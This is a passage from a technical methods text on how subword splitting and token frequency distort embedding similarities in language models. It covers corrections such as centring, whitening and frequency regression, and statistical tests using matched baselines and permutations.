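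One explanation may be that the first piece of a split word is the least useful in BERT. Leaving it out of the average usually gave better results than leaving out the last piece, and its share of the average shrinks as the number of pieces grows. But the comparison is between different words, and those with many pieces may be easier for other reasons, such as long technical terms appearing in more distinctive contexts. Splitting the same words into different numbers of pieces would be a better test.

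Where the words were cut also seemed to matter. When both words were split, nouns with several senses had a correlation of 0.52 if the cuts left their roots intact, but 0.38 if a cut went through a root, as when "saltshaker" was split into "salts", "##hak", "##er". For verbs with several senses, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.32.

CharacterBERT builds each word's vector from its letters instead of subword pieces, so it can be used to check whether splitting explains these results. On the same verbs, its correlations were 0.54 and 0.30, a larger gap than BERT's, so the verbs with intact roots were probably easier regardless of how they were split. CharacterBERT showed no such advantage on the nouns, which makes the position of the cuts a more plausible explanation there.

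### Split and unsplit words need separate scales

The same cosine, such as 0.6, indicates a different degree of similarity for split words than for unsplit words. In BERT, pairs of split words had clearly higher cosines than other pairs, while pairs with one split word tended to have the lowest. Differences in meaning can't explain this, because SPLIT-SIM has the same distribution of reference similarities for pairs with zero, one or two split words.

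Averaging would raise the cosines of split words if all vectors have a part in common. If each piece has a shared part of length s and an individual part of length e, as in the earlier example of rare tokens, averaging p pieces keeps the shared part but shrinks the individual part to e/√p. The cosine between two words with p pieces each is then

s² / (s² + e²/p)

With s = e = 1, the cosine between two words is 0.50 if both are single tokens, 0.67 if both have two pieces and 0.80 if both have four. The cosine between a single-token word and a two-piece word would be 0.58.

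This can't be the whole explanation. It implies that mixed pairs should have intermediate similarity, but Garí Soler and colleagues found that they tended to have the lowest. CharacterBERT, which has no pieces to average, also gave higher cosines to pairs of words that BERT would split. The rarity of these words probably contributes, since rare words also look too similar in BERT for other reasons.

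The difference in scale caused errors on Word-in-Context, a dataset for testing whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a classifier on the cosines of unsplit words, then applied it to split ones. It correctly classified only 18 of 97 pairs with different meanings, because the others had cosines high enough to be classified as having the same meaning. On a sample with equal numbers of each kind of pair, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 70% for unsplit words. CharacterBERT's accuracy was 66% on a similarly balanced set of split words.

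It is therefore safer to convert each cosine to a percentile among random pairs with the same numbers of pieces. A pair of three-piece words at the 95th percentile is closer than about 95% of random pairs of three-piece words. The percentiles put the pairs on a common scale, but they don't make the vectors of split words more accurate.

### How decoders assemble words

SPLIT-SIM's results come from older models, none of them an ordinary left-to-right decoder. There is good evidence that in decoders, the vector for a split word's last piece gradually comes to represent the whole word.

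Feucht and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify nearby tokens from the vectors inside Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At most positions, the classifiers could recover the current and previous tokens from the early layers. At the last token of a multi-token word, their accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers. In "northeastern", for example, they would soon be unable to identify the last token, "astern", from the vector at its position. Feucht and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with the word, though the information about the pieces may still be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

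In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the last piece's vector represents the whole word. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". At each layer, they checked whether the input embedding closest to the last piece's vector was the original word's. This was true for over 80% of words at layer 15, and for 93% in at least one layer.

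Words that Llama 2 always splits have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the right word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer, so the last piece's vector can't be relied on to represent every word.

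They also compared assembled vectors with averages of the pieces' embeddings for adding new words to the model's vocabulary. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the new tokens correctly 17% of the time with assembled vectors and 7% with averages. On Arabic text, the figures were 40% and 12%. The experiment included only words that the model could assemble, so it favoured the assembled vectors. But it suggests that the average of the input embeddings leaves out much of the information the model holds about such a word.

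In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process through twelve decoders. They also artificially split single-token words and measured the cosine between the vectors of the last piece and the intact word near the end of the model. In Llama 2, the cosine was 0.94 when "folder" was split into "fo" and "lder", but only 0.51 when "food" was split into "fo" and "od".

To find where the difference arises, they copied internal vectors from a successful split into a failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. When the two words had the same last piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying the output of the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions, closed 53% of the gap. When they had the same first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the output of the feed-forward network,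 which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring information about the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines the two.

Words split into more pieces needed more layers. In Busigin and Pinter's test, copying the last piece's full vector closed 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-piece words and by the seventh for six-piece words. They were looking for the point at which the vector contains enough for later layers to finish the word. The layers Kaplan and colleagues found for forced splits were later, but they were looking for the point at which the vector already resembles the word's input embedding.

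A fragment's input embedding can mislead because the model soon adds to it or overwrites much of it. When "rolling" is a fragment of "patrolling", its input embedding may be close to that of "spinning", but by the middle layers the vector at that position should be closer to those of words about guards.

*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that vectors composed from subword pieces keep surface features such as word length across models and layers. The vectors for long chemical names could therefore be close together partly because the names are long, even in a later layer.

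### Testing whether segmentation explains a group

The easiest control is to use only single-token words. This removes word fragments and the need to choose how to combine them, but it also selects frequent words. Among one-sense nouns in SPLIT-SIM, pairs of unsplit words had a typical frequency of about 5,600 per billion, compared with 35 per billion for pairs of split words. A result for single-token words may therefore not hold for the rare technical terms that many claims are about.

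Rare words need to be compared with words split into the same number of pieces. For example, researchers can compare three-piece drug names with other three-piece words of similar frequency. Excluding pairs that share a piece, or at least reporting them separately, also helps. Drug names often share endings, and averaging the vectors of their pieces would make them neighbours even if the model encoded no medical information.

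Another control is to segment the same word in different ways. A researcher can feed the model "advanced" as one token, as "ad" and "vanced", or as "advance" and "d". Since the word stays the same, any change in its neighbours must come from the segmentation. If the same neighbours appear under several segmentations, we can be fairly confident that the tokenizer didn't create the grouping.

If the group disappears, the reason is less clear, because the model may have failed to process an unfamiliar split. Linguistic intuition doesn't always predict these failures. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 handled "ad" and "vanced" well but not "advance" and "d". After the second version, it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". Garí Soler and colleagues saw a similar problem when they split BERT's input with FLOTA, a tokenizer meant to follow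 word structure more closely. For pairs of split nouns with one sense, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.34. This was partly because FLOTA sometimes drops letters, but even pairs that kept all their letters did worse than with BERT's own tokenizer. It's therefore worth checking first that the last piece's vector still resembles the intact word's, and leaving out splits that fail.

This check works only for words that have a single-token form. Busigin and Pinter note that they can't say whether the same process handles rare words, technical terms and names that the tokenizer always splits. For those words, a researcher can still compare several artificial splits with the tokenizer's normal split, but has no single-token form as a reference.

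Repeating the test in a model with another tokenizer covers these words too. Llama 3's vocabulary has four times as many tokens as Llama 2's, so it leaves more words whole. If a group appears in both models even though their tokenizers split its members differently, splitting is unlikely to explain it. If the group appears in only one model, the cause could also be the training data or the size of the model.

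A cleaner test would use models that differ only in their tokenizers. Land and Meister trained such models with 298 million parameters. Some used ordinary leading spaces, while others marked word boundaries separately, so that a whole word kept the same form with or without a space before it. The new scheme slightly improved prediction in English and Russian but not in Korean. They didn't compare the models' neighbour lists, but that comparison would show directly which neighbours depend on how the tokenizer handles spaces.

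## Centring, whitening and removing a frequency direction

Comparing words with the same number of pieces controls for splitting without changing the vectors. Another approach is to remove the part of each vector that comes from frequency before computing similarities. Most of the usual corrections don't use token counts. They remove the largest patterns in the matrix, on the assumption that frequency causes them.

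All of these corrections use statistics, such as a mean or a variance, estimated from the whole set of vectors. Under-trained tokens can distort those estimates, so it makes sense to exclude them first.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring a set of V vectors means subtracting their mean, μ = (1/V) Σ wᵢ, from each vector wᵢ. This removes any component they all share. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) lists five sets of English word vectors, and in each set the norm of the mean is between about a quarter and a half of the average norm.

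Centring works less well when only some tokens have the shared part, as the account of rare tokens in output matrices suggests. Suppose a vocabulary has 90 rare tokens and 10 frequent ones, and u is a unit vector. Each rare token's vector is 3u plus an individual part of length 1, and each frequent token's vector is just an individual part of length 3. The individual parts are perpendicular to u and to each other, and we ignore their small contribution to the mean.

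The plain mean is then 0.9 × 3u = 2.7u. Subtracting it leaves the rare tokens with 0.3u and gives the frequent tokens −2.7u, which they didn't have before.

| Correction | Cosine of two rare tokens | Cosine of two frequent tokens | Cosine of one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subtract the plain mean, 2.7u | 0.08 | 0.45 | −0.19 |
| Subtract the frequency-weighted mean, 0.15u | 0.89 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
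| Subtract each band's own mean, 3u or 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Plain centring breaks up the cluster of rare tokens but creates a cluster of frequent tokens, which were not similar to each other before. The average cosine over all pairs falls from 0.73 to 0.04, so anyone who checked only that average would conclude that the correction had worked.

The weighted mean weights each token by how often it occurs. If frequent tokens make up 95% of the text, the mean is 0.05 × 3u = 0.15u. Subtracting it barely moves the frequent tokens and leaves the rare cluster almost intact.

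Centring within frequency bands fixes both problems in this example. The researcher divides the vocabulary into bands and subtracts each band's mean vector from the vectors of its tokens. Real vocabularies have no sharp border between rare and frequent tokens, so the bands need to be narrow enough that the shared part hardly changes within them, but contain enough tokens to give a stable mean.

A low average cosine is also poor evidence that the vectors spread evenly around their mean. Vectors are isotropic in the strict sense if their variance is the same in every direction. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, point out that the average cosine is close to zero whenever the mean is zero, whatever the shape of the data. They fine-tuned three BERT-type models with Gao and colleagues' penalty on the average cosine and found that the penalty acted like centring.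 The models' last layers still scored between 0.004 and 0.007 on a scale where 1 means equal variance in every direction.

### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, goes a step further. It centres the vectors, finds their principal components u₁, u₂, … in order of variance, and removes the first D:

w′ = w̃ − Σ (uᵢ · w̃) uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to D

where w̃ is the centred vector. As a rule of thumb, Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. They used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe, which both have 300 dimensions.

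In the 100-token example, the top component after plain centring is u, so removing it leaves only the individual parts, and all the cosines become zero. The next ten components come from the individual parts of the frequent tokens. Removing those too would erase everything that distinguishes the frequent tokens from each other, so the choice of D matters a great deal.

On seven benchmarks of word similarity, all-but-the-top usually brought cosines closer to human ratings. GloVe's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a benchmark of rare words but fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on an older set of 65 pairs. Word2vec's gains were mostly around 0.01 or less. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same procedure to contextual vectors after reducing each word to a single vector, and treats the number of components removed as a setting to tune.

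*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) justifies the method on the grounds that the top components encode frequency, which is arguably unrelated to a word's meaning. The first claim doesn't hold for every model. In the output matrix of GPT-OSS-120B, Miyashita found that the strongest direction favours punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", which looks like frequency. But the third strongest favours nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries", and the ninth favours software terms such as "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors". In Gemma-2-2B, the third strongest favours French adjectives, and the fifteenth favours adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably".

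GPT-OSS-120B has 2,880 dimensions, so the rule of thumb would remove 29 components. These could well include the direction for software terms, and removing it would delete most of the evidence for a real group. (Miyashita didn't centre the matrix first, so the components wouldn't match his directions exactly.) The rule came from vectors with a tenth as many dimensions, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for larger ones. It is safer to correlate each component with log frequency, read the tokens at both ends of it, and remove it only if it seems to mainly encode frequency.

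### Whitening

Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all the same variance. After centring, the researcher computes the covariance matrix C, which records how much the vectors vary along each component and how the components vary together. The corrected vector is

w′ = C^(−½) (w − μ)

In practice, whitening means rotating the vectors onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Different versions of whitening differ only by a rotation, so they all give the same cosines, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) shows.

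Interpretability researchers still use this transform on output embeddings. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it before studying how a model arranges concepts in different languages. The paper's formula averages over tokens, and the result depends on whether that average is over vocabulary entries or over occurrences in text.

There is also some evidence that whitening helps. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a matrix of output embeddings. These autoencoders break each vector down into a few features from a large learned set. Without whitening, the features seemed to have no coherent meaning. For "Queen", for instance, at least two features responded most strongly to the same few spellings of "king". This is a judgement from reading examples, though, and it doesn't test whether frequency was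 the cause.

Whitening shrinks the strongest directions and magnifies the weakest. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that after whitening, the k strongest of d directions account for k/d of the average squared norm, whatever their share was before. In CLIP, a model that encodes images, the 95 strongest of 768 directions accounted for about two thirds of the average squared norm, and whitening would cut this to 12%. A strong frequency direction would shrink in the same way and have little influence on cosine similarity afterwards. But the weak directions may consist largely of noise, and whitening gives them the same weight as the strong ones.

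### Weighting by frequency

Zipfian whitening, which Yokoi and colleagues propose, uses each word's relative frequency p(w) in both steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean, μ = Σ p(w) w, and subtract it from every vector.
2. Multiply each centred vector by √p(w) and stack the results into a matrix.
3. Find the principal directions of that matrix and its singular values, which measure how far it extends along each.
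4. Rotate the centred vectors (without the √p(w)) onto those directions and divide each component by its singular value.

They tested the method on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 56.98 |
| Plain centring | 45.17 | 55.85 |
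| Weighted centring | 52.25 | 58.84 |
| All-but-the-top | 54.28 | 56.98 |
| Plain whitening | 52.21 | 56.03 |
| Weighted whitening | 66.92 | 66.50 |

Weighting improved both steps, and unweighted centring lowered the scores. For contextual vectors, the weighting happens automatically, because a sample of running text already contains each word in proportion to its frequency. Whitening with this natural weighting raised BERT's score from 63.75 to 64.91, but lowered it to 60.53 when Yokoi and colleagues cancelled the weighting so that every word counted equally.

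### Why a better score doesn't show that frequency is gone

These improvements are large, but weighted whitening moves information about frequency into the norm rather than removing it. Yokoi and colleagues plotted the norms of the 500 most frequent words against −log p(w), a measure of how informative a word is. The norm rose as words became rarer after weighted whitening, but not after plain whitening. Rarer words have longer vectors because they contribute little to the weighted covariance, so the method does little to limit their norms.

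The vectors encode frequency in their length, which probably explains part of the gain on this task. The test represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, in which longer vectors count for more. If "isotropy" has a longer vector than "the", it has more influence on the average, as it should in a comparison of topics. Comparing single words by cosine would gain nothing from this, because cosine ignores length, while Euclidean distance would reintroduce the frequency effect.

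Sentences also consist mostly of common words, so changes to rare words barely affect sentence benchmark scores. In the 100-token example, weighted centring left the rare cluster at 0.89. A correction like that could improve a sentence score and still produce misleading neighbour lists for technical terms.

### Regressing out log frequency

The corrections so far reach frequency indirectly. A more direct method is to predict each vector from the token's count and keep what the prediction leaves over:

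wᵢ = a + b log nᵢ + rᵢ

In this formula, nᵢ is the token's count, a and b are vectors fitted by least squares, and rᵢ is the corrected vector. The vector b describes how embeddings shift as frequency rises. If one component of b is 0.2, the correction subtracts 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 more from that component of a token's embedding than it does for a token with a tenth of the count.

One can also remove a frequency direction from every vector, which doesn't require an accurate count for each token once the direction is known. But it is easy to remove the wrong direction. The regression in the section on recording frequency estimated the direction d that best predicts log frequency, and removing d can leave a lot of frequency information in the vectors.

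Suppose two components each equal log frequency, scaled to variance 1, plus independent noise. The noise variance is 1 in the first component and 0.5 in the second. The best prediction of log frequency gives the second component twice the weight of the first, so d points along (1, 2), and the projection onto d has a correlation of 0.87 with log frequency. Deleting d leaves only the direction (2, −1), and the projection onto it still has a correlation of 0.43. The direction to delete is b, which here points along (1, 1), because that leaves only the difference between the two components, which contains only noise.

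Both methods assume that embeddings change linearly with log frequency. If a component averages 1 for tokens with 100 occurrences, 0 for those with 10,000 and 1 again for those with a million, the fitted slope is zero and the regression removes nothing. Centring within frequency bands would remove this pattern, as would adding the square of log frequency to the regression. Such curves are plausible, since norms sometimes rise and then fall with frequency.

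No one seems to have published tests of these methods on the neighbour lists of recent language models, so there is no standard result to compare with.

### Is anisotropy a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether the unevenness is a defect, as people who whiten embeddings usually assume. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, review evidence on both sides. More even vectors have done better on word similarity, document retrieval and tasks across languages. But Ding and colleagues (2022) advised against applying such corrections to transformers, and Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that highly anisotropic representations gave good clusters. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes from the same literature that the best level of isotropy may depend on the task.

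Mickus and colleagues argue that isotropy conflicts with good clustering because it requires pushing all points apart, including members of the same group. Good clusters need small distances within groups and large distances between them.

This is too strong as a general statement. Four tight clusters at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal variance in both dimensions, so they are perfectly isotropic and perfectly clustered. Isotropy and clustering do conflict when there are few clusters and many dimensions, as is usual in classification, because k tight clusters can spread over at most k − 1 dimensions. When Mickus and colleagues adjusted sentence and word vectors to suit four classification tasks, the vectors became more clustered and less isotropic during training. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

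Rudman and Eickhoff tested how isotropy affects performance by adding a term to the training loss that could raise or lower isotropy. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks. Lowering isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 model-task combinations, and raising it generally hurt performance. However, most of the gains were below one percentage point, and some may have come from tuning the new method's extra settings. The experiment also covered only fine-tuning, so encouraging isotropy from the start of training might have a different effect.

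More recent work also suggests that the uneven directions are useful. In several encoders and decoders, Bernas and colleagues used the models' internal vectors to identify a small set of directions associated with concepts. The training gradients were unusually strong along these directions compared with an equal number of others. If training concentrates on the directions that represent concepts, then learning produces some of the anisotropy, and removing it would remove some of what the model learned.

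The dispute shows that a more isotropic matrix isn't necessarily better, so isotropy is a poor target for a correction. It doesn't show that raw cosines are safe to interpret, because encoding frequency can help a model and still mislead someone reading its neighbour lists.

### How a correction can erase a real group

Whitening can flatten the clusters that a claim of semantic grouping depends on. Suppose a matrix has 100 dimensions and contains equal numbers of legal and medical tokens. The two groups' means are 20 apart along one dimension, and every dimension also has noise with a variance of 1. After centring, two tokens from the same group have a typical cosine of 0.50 and two from different groups have −0.50. The dimension that separates the groups has a variance of 101, so whitening divides its values by about 10 and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. The typical cosines become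 0.01 and −0.01, while random variation between individual pairs is about ten times larger, so the grouping would be very hard to see in a neighbour list.

Corrections that use frequency directly can cause a similar loss, because frequency is related to meaning. Suppose a frequency band contains 200 tokens, and 80 of them are drug names that share a medical component of length 1. Every token in the band also has an individual part of length 1. The band's mean then includes 0.4 of the medical component. Subtracting the mean cuts the cosine between drug names from 0.50 to 0.26. It also raises the cosine between the other tokens from 0 to 0.14, because they all now share a negative medical component.

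Estimating the correction without the tokens under test can reduce this problem. If the band's mean comes only from the 120 other tokens, it contains no medical component, and the drug names keep their cosine of 0.50. The same applies to regression and whitening. Leaving those tokens out doesn't help if the rest of the vocabulary has the same link between frequency and topic, for example because most rare tokens in a medical model are medical terms. The data then can't fully separate frequency from topic.

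Whitening is particularly risky with a small set of tokens. Take n tokens in a space with at least n − 1 dimensions, and whiten them using their own mean and covariance, leaving out directions with no variance. Unless some of the vectors are redundant (if two are identical, for example), every pair ends up with exactly the same cosine:

cos = −1 / (n − 1)

For thirty tokens, the cosine similarity after whitening is −0.03 for every pair, whether the tokens are synonyms or random strings. There are enough dimensions to make all the tokens equidistant, and whitening does so. A researcher could mistake the result for proof that the original group was an artefact.

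With more tokens than dimensions, the cosines can differ but remain small. If all the whitened vectors have the same norm, the root mean square cosine is √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For d = 4,096, this is 0.007 with 5,000 tokens and 0.015 with 50,000, compared with 0.016 for random directions. Whitening therefore guarantees nearly perpendicular vectors, so we learn nothing about the tokens from finding them.

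Covariance estimates are unreliable when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff addressed this with shrinkage, which averages the covariance of the small sample with that of a much larger one. For a group of thirty tokens, the simplest version is to estimate the mean and covariance from the rest of the vocabulary and apply them to the group. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing also keeps the directions with the least variance from being amplified too much. Yokoi and colleagues warn about those directions because the vectors of rare words are often far from fully trained.

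### Checking the corrected vectors

The most direct way to check a correction is to test whether the corrected vectors still predict frequency. If the researcher has regressed log frequency out of a set of vectors, a linear regression on the same set can't recover it, because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with log frequency. A fair test therefore uses separate tokens to estimate the correction, train the predictor and measure its accuracy, for example by splitting the vocabulary at random into thirds. Repeating the test with shuffled frequency counts shows how much accuracy to expect by chance.

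Vectors can pass the linear test and still carry frequency information in their norms. After centring within bands, the 90 rare tokens in the example have norm 1 and the 10 frequent ones have norm 3. No linear direction separates the two groups on average, but their norms separate them perfectly. A non-linear predictor, such as a small neural network, would also find this difference, so it's worth running one on the corrected vectors and again after scaling them to length 1. If it succeeds only on the unscaled vectors, the remaining information is in the norm, which does not affect cosine similarity.

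Linear corrections can leave other traces. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* notes that whitening standardizes the mean and variance but not more complex features of the distribution, such as skew. Rare tokens could therefore still form a recognizable shape in the whitened space.

The last check is to count, for each token, how many of its ten nearest neighbours are in its own frequency band, and to compare this with the band's share of all the candidates. With ten bands of equal size, about one neighbour in ten would be in the same band if frequency had no influence. If the average was four before the correction and is 1.5 afterwards, most of the effect has gone. The average need not fall to one, because words with related meanings, such as "car" and "truck", can also have similar frequencies.

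Results should be reported separately for each band, with a count of the neighbours that come from each of the other bands. In the band-centred example, two rare tokens are 1.41 apart, a rare and a frequent token are 3.16 apart, and two frequent tokens are 4.24 apart. By Euclidean distance, the ten nearest neighbours of every token are all rare. The frequent tokens have no neighbours from their own band, so they would seem to pass the test even though frequency determines every list.

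## Matched comparisons, permutation tests and regression

All of these corrections change the vectors, and each can remove some meaning along with frequency. A researcher can instead leave the vectors unchanged and test whether the group's tokens are closer together than other tokens of the same frequency, form and length.

### Why a random baseline is too weak

The usual baseline is a set of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Suppose one token in five is rare, any two rare tokens have a cosine of 0.50 regardless of meaning, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0. Both tokens in a random pair are rare 4% of the time, so random pairs average 0.02. Thirty rare village names would average 0.50, but so would thirty rare words with unrelated meanings.

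A significance test against random tokens would give a tiny p-value here (the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work). The names aren't a random sample of the vocabulary, but that isn't evidence about their meaning. Using more names wouldn't help, because the difference from random tokens is real and a larger sample only makes it easier to detect. A better baseline is a matched null, the result expected from random token sets with the same frequency, form and, where relevant, norm as the names.

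### Building matched sets

1. Define the group from an outside source, such as a legal dictionary, without looking at the vectors.
2. For each token in the group, list candidates with a similar count, the same form (leading space, capitals, script) and a similar length in characters. For split words, match the number of pieces too. Leave out under-trained tokens and other legal terms.
3. Draw one candidate for each token, using no candidate twice.
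4. Compute the average pairwise cosine of the drawn set, then repeat the draw many times.

The effect size is the group's average cosine minus the average over the drawn sets. It is easy to skip the first step, choosing the group before looking at the cosines, but a group chosen because its tokens were close together will have a higher average cosine than almost any matched set, even if the vectors are random.

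Frequency bands need some care because they can differ greatly in width and in how many words they hold. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) divided 222,144 words from Wikipedia into bands that were mostly half a power of ten wide. The lowest band, from 100 to 316 occurrences, had 116,340 words. The highest, from 1 million to over 100 million, had only 117.

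A frequency band can be too wide even when it has plenty of words. In their counts, each band has about half as many words as the one below. If words thin out at the same rate within the lowest band, half of its words occur fewer than about 160 times. A group whose words all occur about 300 times would then be compared with words that are typically only half as common. A safer method is to set a maximum difference in log count for each token, called a caliper, and then check that the group and the drawn sets have nearly the same average log count.

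The top of the frequency range has too few candidates. If a group includes 30 of those 117 very common words, 87 are left to draw from. Two comparison sets of 30 would share about ten words on average, so a few unusual words could affect most of the sets.

Some tokens, such as a long technical term common enough to be a single token, may have no counterpart of the same length and frequency. Researchers can relax the matching criteria in an order decided beforehand, perhaps length first and frequency last, or drop the token and limit the claim to the rest. If most of the group has no match, the frequency ranges barely overlap and the comparison can't separate meaning from frequency. A regression would still produce an estimate, but only by extending a fitted line into a region with no data.

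Matching token by token also doesn't control for properties of pairs, such as a shared ending. Penicillin-type drugs share the ending "-cillin", but words drawn one at a time rarely have an ending in common. A fairer comparison is another family of words with a common ending, such as place names in "-ville", though these also share a topic.

### Shuffling labels within matched groups

A permutation test gives a p-value for the comparison. Suppose each of 20 legal words has three matches, which makes 20 groups of four. Each shuffle picks one word at random from every group, labels it "legal", and computes the average cosine among the 20 labelled words. If the legal words are no closer to each other than their matches would be, the average cosine under the real labels should be typical of the shuffled averages.

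Shuffling labels over the whole vocabulary would bring back the weak baseline, because "legal" could then land on words of any frequency. Statisticians call each matched group of four words an exchangeability block, meaning that swapping labels inside it shouldn't matter if the hypothesis of no effect is true. This fails if the legal word is usually the most common of its four, so the test is reliable only if the words are well matched.

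If b of m shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If b of m shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 999 shuffles and 11 such results, p is 0.012. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why b/m is wrong. If the labels are arbitrary, the real result is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in a ranking of itself and the shuffles, and in b + 1 of those places at most b shuffles match or beat it.

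Estimating a p-value as b/m, where b is the number of the m shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, produces too many false positives. At a threshold of α, the false positive rate is (⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1), where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 100 shuffles and a threshold of 1%, the rate is about 2%. The problem is worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them. Testing thousands of candidate token groups would cause the same problem.

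Some software divides by the number of permutations. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that this is fine if the original labelling counts as one of them. The number of distinct labellings also limits the p-value. Twenty groups of four allow 4²⁰ labellings, or about a trillion, but five matched pairs allow only 32, so p can't go below 1/32, or about 0.03. Random shuffles of so few labellings would repeat, making the formula's p-values too large, so it is better to use all 32.

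Researchers often test the same group in every layer of a model, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes a solution for brain images that also works here. In each shuffle, researchers apply the same shuffled labels to all layers and record only the largest result. Comparing each layer's real result with these maxima corrects for testing every layer. Cosines have different scales in different layers, so each layer's results need to be standardized against its own shuffles before the maximum is taken.

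A high p-value is informative only if the test could have found a real effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that Pythia computes differently for tokens in four frequency bands. They also ran their method on small transformers that they had trained to use two different rules, and it detected the difference. They reported that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. A similarity study could check its test on a familiar group, such as colours, with the same number of tokens as the group being studied.

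### Regression on pairs of tokens

Matching becomes difficult when there are many covariates, or when relatedness comes in degrees. A regression can then use every pair of tokens:

sᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁Rᵢⱼ + β₂Fᵢⱼ + β₃Dᵢⱼ + β₄Oᵢⱼ + β₅Nᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of tokens i and j, and Rᵢⱼ is their semantic relation, for example a human rating, or 1 if both are legal terms and 0 otherwise. F and D are the mean and absolute difference of their log frequencies, O is their string overlap, N is their mean norm and ε is the residual. A separate term for the difference in norm may help. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much more similar related pairs are than unrelated pairs with the same values of the other variables.

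The regression needs both frequency terms, the mean and the difference, because frequency can affect similarity in two ways. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found both effects in static word vectors trained on Wikipedia. In word2vec, FastText and GloVe, pairs of frequent words had the highest average cosines, which the mean can capture. In GloVe, words also tended to have higher cosines with others in their own frequency band, which the difference can capture.

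Partial RSA does much the same with correlations. Before correlating the model's pairwise distances with distances based on meaning, it removes the part of each that a control matrix can predict. With x for the model's distances, y for the semantic ones and z for a single control,

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If the model's distances correlate at 0.30 with meaning and 0.50 with frequency difference, and meaning and frequency difference correlate at 0.40, the partial correlation between distances and meaning, controlling for frequency difference, is 0.13, less than half of the original correlation.

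*Compositionality in the semantic network* (Ciapparelli, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) used partial RSA with rank correlations on brain scans from 85 people who read two-word phrases. The analysis controlled for spelling distance, concreteness, differences in log word frequency and whether two phrases came from the same scanning run. The same controls would be incomplete for token embeddings because they include the difference in frequency but not the mean. Two words with 100 occurrences each have a frequency difference of zero, as do two words with a million each, so if rare words cluster together, this control can't fully account for it.

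Frequency could also make two models look alike when a researcher compares their geometry. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar problem in image models. They compared networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method related to RSA. Two networks with random noise added to their weights scored 0.99, while a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it scored only 0.95. The early layers of all these networks largely preserved the similarities between input images. After Cui and colleagues regressed the input similarities out of each network's similarity matrix, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72. To apply this method to two language models, a researcher would regress out the matrices for frequency and string overlap.

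### Pairs that share a token

A hundred tokens form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations. If one token is a hub, all 99 of its pairs have unusually high similarity. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* makes the same point about people, where one unusual person affects a whole row and column of the data.

The effect on the standard error can be large. With n tokens, each pair shares a token with 2(n − 2) other pairs. If the errors of such pairs have a correlation of ρ and all other pairs are independent, the variance of the average similarity is

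1 + 2(n − 2)ρ

times what it would be with independent pairs. For 100 tokens and a correlation of just 0.05, this is 10.8. The 4,950 pairs then carry about as much information as 460 independent ones, and the usual standard error is over three times too small.

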